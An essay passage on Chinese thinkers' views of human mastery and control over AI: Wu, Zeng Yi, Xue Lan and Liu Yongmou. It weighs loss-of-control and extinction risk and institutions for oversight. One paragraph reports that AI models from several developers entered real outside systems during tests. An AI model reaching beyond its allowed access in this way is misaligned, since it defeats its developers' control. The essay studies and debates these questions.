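Wu's closing call for everyone to be technology's master (主人) and not its servant (奴仆) sounds, on its own, like the instrumental view, in which the master has to know what they want before the servant starts work. Zhu takes a view of this kind, holding that AI is neither good nor evil in itself and must always serve people and never dominate them. Li Zhengfeng and Liu Yaoyao think that digital technology and AI have already disturbed the old relation of master and subordinate, because machines now replace mental as well as physical work.

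Wu's word for "master", 主人, means the master of a house or of a servant, so an English reader can't defend Wu by taking it in the sense of mastering the violin. The word's political use helps Wu more. Chinese speakers call the people the masters of their country, which doesn't imply that the people stand outside the country or are unshaped by living there. They are its masters if they have a say in how it is run.

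The most consistent reading of Wu's remark is roughly that people are technology's masters as long as they can examine how it is changing them and can change it in turn. They become servants when they lose this ability or stop using it. On this reading, a student who hands all their homework to a chatbot is becoming a servant, even though the chatbot follows every instruction.

This reading has drawbacks. Zhu can draw a red line that AI must not cross, whereas mastery in Wu's sense comes in degrees, and people can lose it without noticing. The word "everyone" also becomes hard to take literally. A student can close the chatbot, but a delivery rider can't negotiate a route set by software, and a job applicant may not know that software rejected them. Such people can be masters only through something like a union, a court or a legislature. On the consistent reading, Wu's remark therefore requires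 institutions that Wu does not describe, even though it sounds like personal advice.

### Making AI and controlling it

Even good institutions might fail, because people can't necessarily control AI just because they make it. Controlling something means being able to get the outcome you want, or at least prevent the ones you don't. Drivers in a traffic jam all help create and influence it, but they fail to control it because they don't coordinate. People can also fail because they don't understand what they have made. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta each confirmed that their AI models had entered real outside systems during tests, even though the developers had a great deal of influence over these models.

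Wu might answer that human decisions, such as how to set up the tests, lay behind these cases too, and that people can decide differently next time. This is true and a reason to keep trying, but it supports the caution in "cautious optimism" more than the optimism.

Wu's claim that human activity always influences AI may also become less reassuring with time. In a July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, published in English as Pekingnology's *Let's Talk It Through* (2026), Xue calls loss of control the most concerning kind of AI risk and says it has already begun to emerge. One worry Xue describes is that AI could repeatedly improve itself without human engineers. People would then have influenced the later systems only indirectly, through the earlier ones they built.

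If technology shapes what people want, as Wu's view implies, people might stop caring about control over AI and could then lose it without any AI system resisting them. Discussions of losing control usually miss this risk because they assume that people will want to keep it.

### Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and Liu Yongmou

Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026 that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI. If they want to give up that responsibility, Zeng said, they have reached the point of losing control. The news site Guancha reported the remarks in *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Zeng starts from bleaker premises than Wu, arguing that people have not found a way to keep AI from exploiting human weaknesses, so there is a constant risk that it will replace them and drive them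 to extinction. Zeng also says no one will ever build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe, and concludes that people should use AI as a tool to assist them and never to make their decisions.

The premises don't fully support this conclusion. Surgeons aren't completely safe either, yet patients let them make decisions during an operation. Justifying a ban on handing decisions to AI requires comparing its errors with those of the people it would replace, including how bad the worst errors could be. But Zeng treats control as a task at which people can fail, which is better than inferring that people control AI from the fact that they made it. Zeng's claim that AI *should* be a tool is also compatible with the constitutive claim. It amounts to asking people to keep AI in that role, which would be unnecessary if technology could never be anything else.

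Zeng assigns the duty to humanity in general. Xue says more about who would carry it out, and starts from a view close to Wu's, that technology and society evolve together. Xue's main example is the car. For its first decade or two it was an amusement for the rich. Then Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300, and governments built roads for cars. Petrol stations, loans and insurance followed, along with driving licences, traffic lights and traffic law. Xue wants a comparable system for AI, with audits, certification, rules on who is liable when AI fails, and "sandboxes" where developers can test new systems under supervision. Values such as fairness would become requirements that inspectors can measure and enforce, and monitoring would continue while a system runs.

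This gives Wu's "adjustment" the content it lacks. But the history of the car also contains a warning that Xue does not mention. After the Second World War, according to Pekingnology's translation, American families moved to suburbs and commuted by car, and shops followed them. By then, many of the voters and officials who might have restricted cars needed one to get to work. Licences and traffic lights made driving safer, but they also helped to build a society that could hardly give it up. Much of Xue's speech is about how to get AI into wide use, so the same could happen with AI. There may also be less time to notice, because AI can arrive like a tsunami, Xue says in the interview, whereas societies once had decades or even a century to absorb a new technology.

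Xue rejects Wu's choice of words. People now often call the relationship with AI a partnership, which Xue takes to mean that humans are not AI's masters and that AI should never become theirs. But Xue also insists that humanity must keep ultimate control. The interviewer pointed out that a partner seems to be an agent in its own right, and Xue agreed that people would probably disagree about this. A partner who can always be overruled is more like an employee, so Xue's view still relies on the idea of a master.

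Liu Yongmou, a philosopher of technology at Renmin University, has little patience with wholesale criticism of technology in Heidegger's manner and would rather philosophers made workable recommendations than kept discussing subjectivity. According to Liu, no experiment can settle whether technology is a tool or an independent force. Liu thinks people are really disputing whether they can control technology, which depends on their choices. In an essay that the platform Mana published in Arabic translation as *أخلاقيات التكنولوجيا* ("Technology Ethics"), Liu asks whether people have the will and courage to control it and, more importantly, what they are ready to sacrifice.

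Liu Yongmou calls this a Marxist view on which technology is a tool, but it also contains a useful challenge to Wu. Liu grants that humans and machines will certainly go on evolving together, but the result could be human extinction, so people have to choose strategies that protect their own welfare. The claim that people become themselves through technology also leaves open whether they will become anything they would now want to be. "Adjustment" can also require sacrifice. To keep doctors able to diagnose unaided, a hospital would have to give them hours of slower practice, and some patients might get worse diagnoses as a result.

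Liu Yongmou goes too far in saying that the answer lies in human choices and not in the technology. A company might be willing to give up a year's profits and still not know how to make a model safe. It could choose not to build the model, but that is a much larger sacrifice, and its rivals might not do the same.

Another difficulty is that technology may weaken people's wish to control it. In Liu Yongmou's own example, smartphones are so enjoyable that some people ask why they would need a partner. Someone who asks this seriously may no longer want to control the phone. It is easier to leave a phone in another room at nine in the evening than to put it down at midnight, and a society might similarly do better to establish exams without AI and unaided practice for doctors while many people still remember why they matter. Later generations may have good reasons to drop these arrangements,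 but they will be better able to decide this if some people can still do the work without AI.
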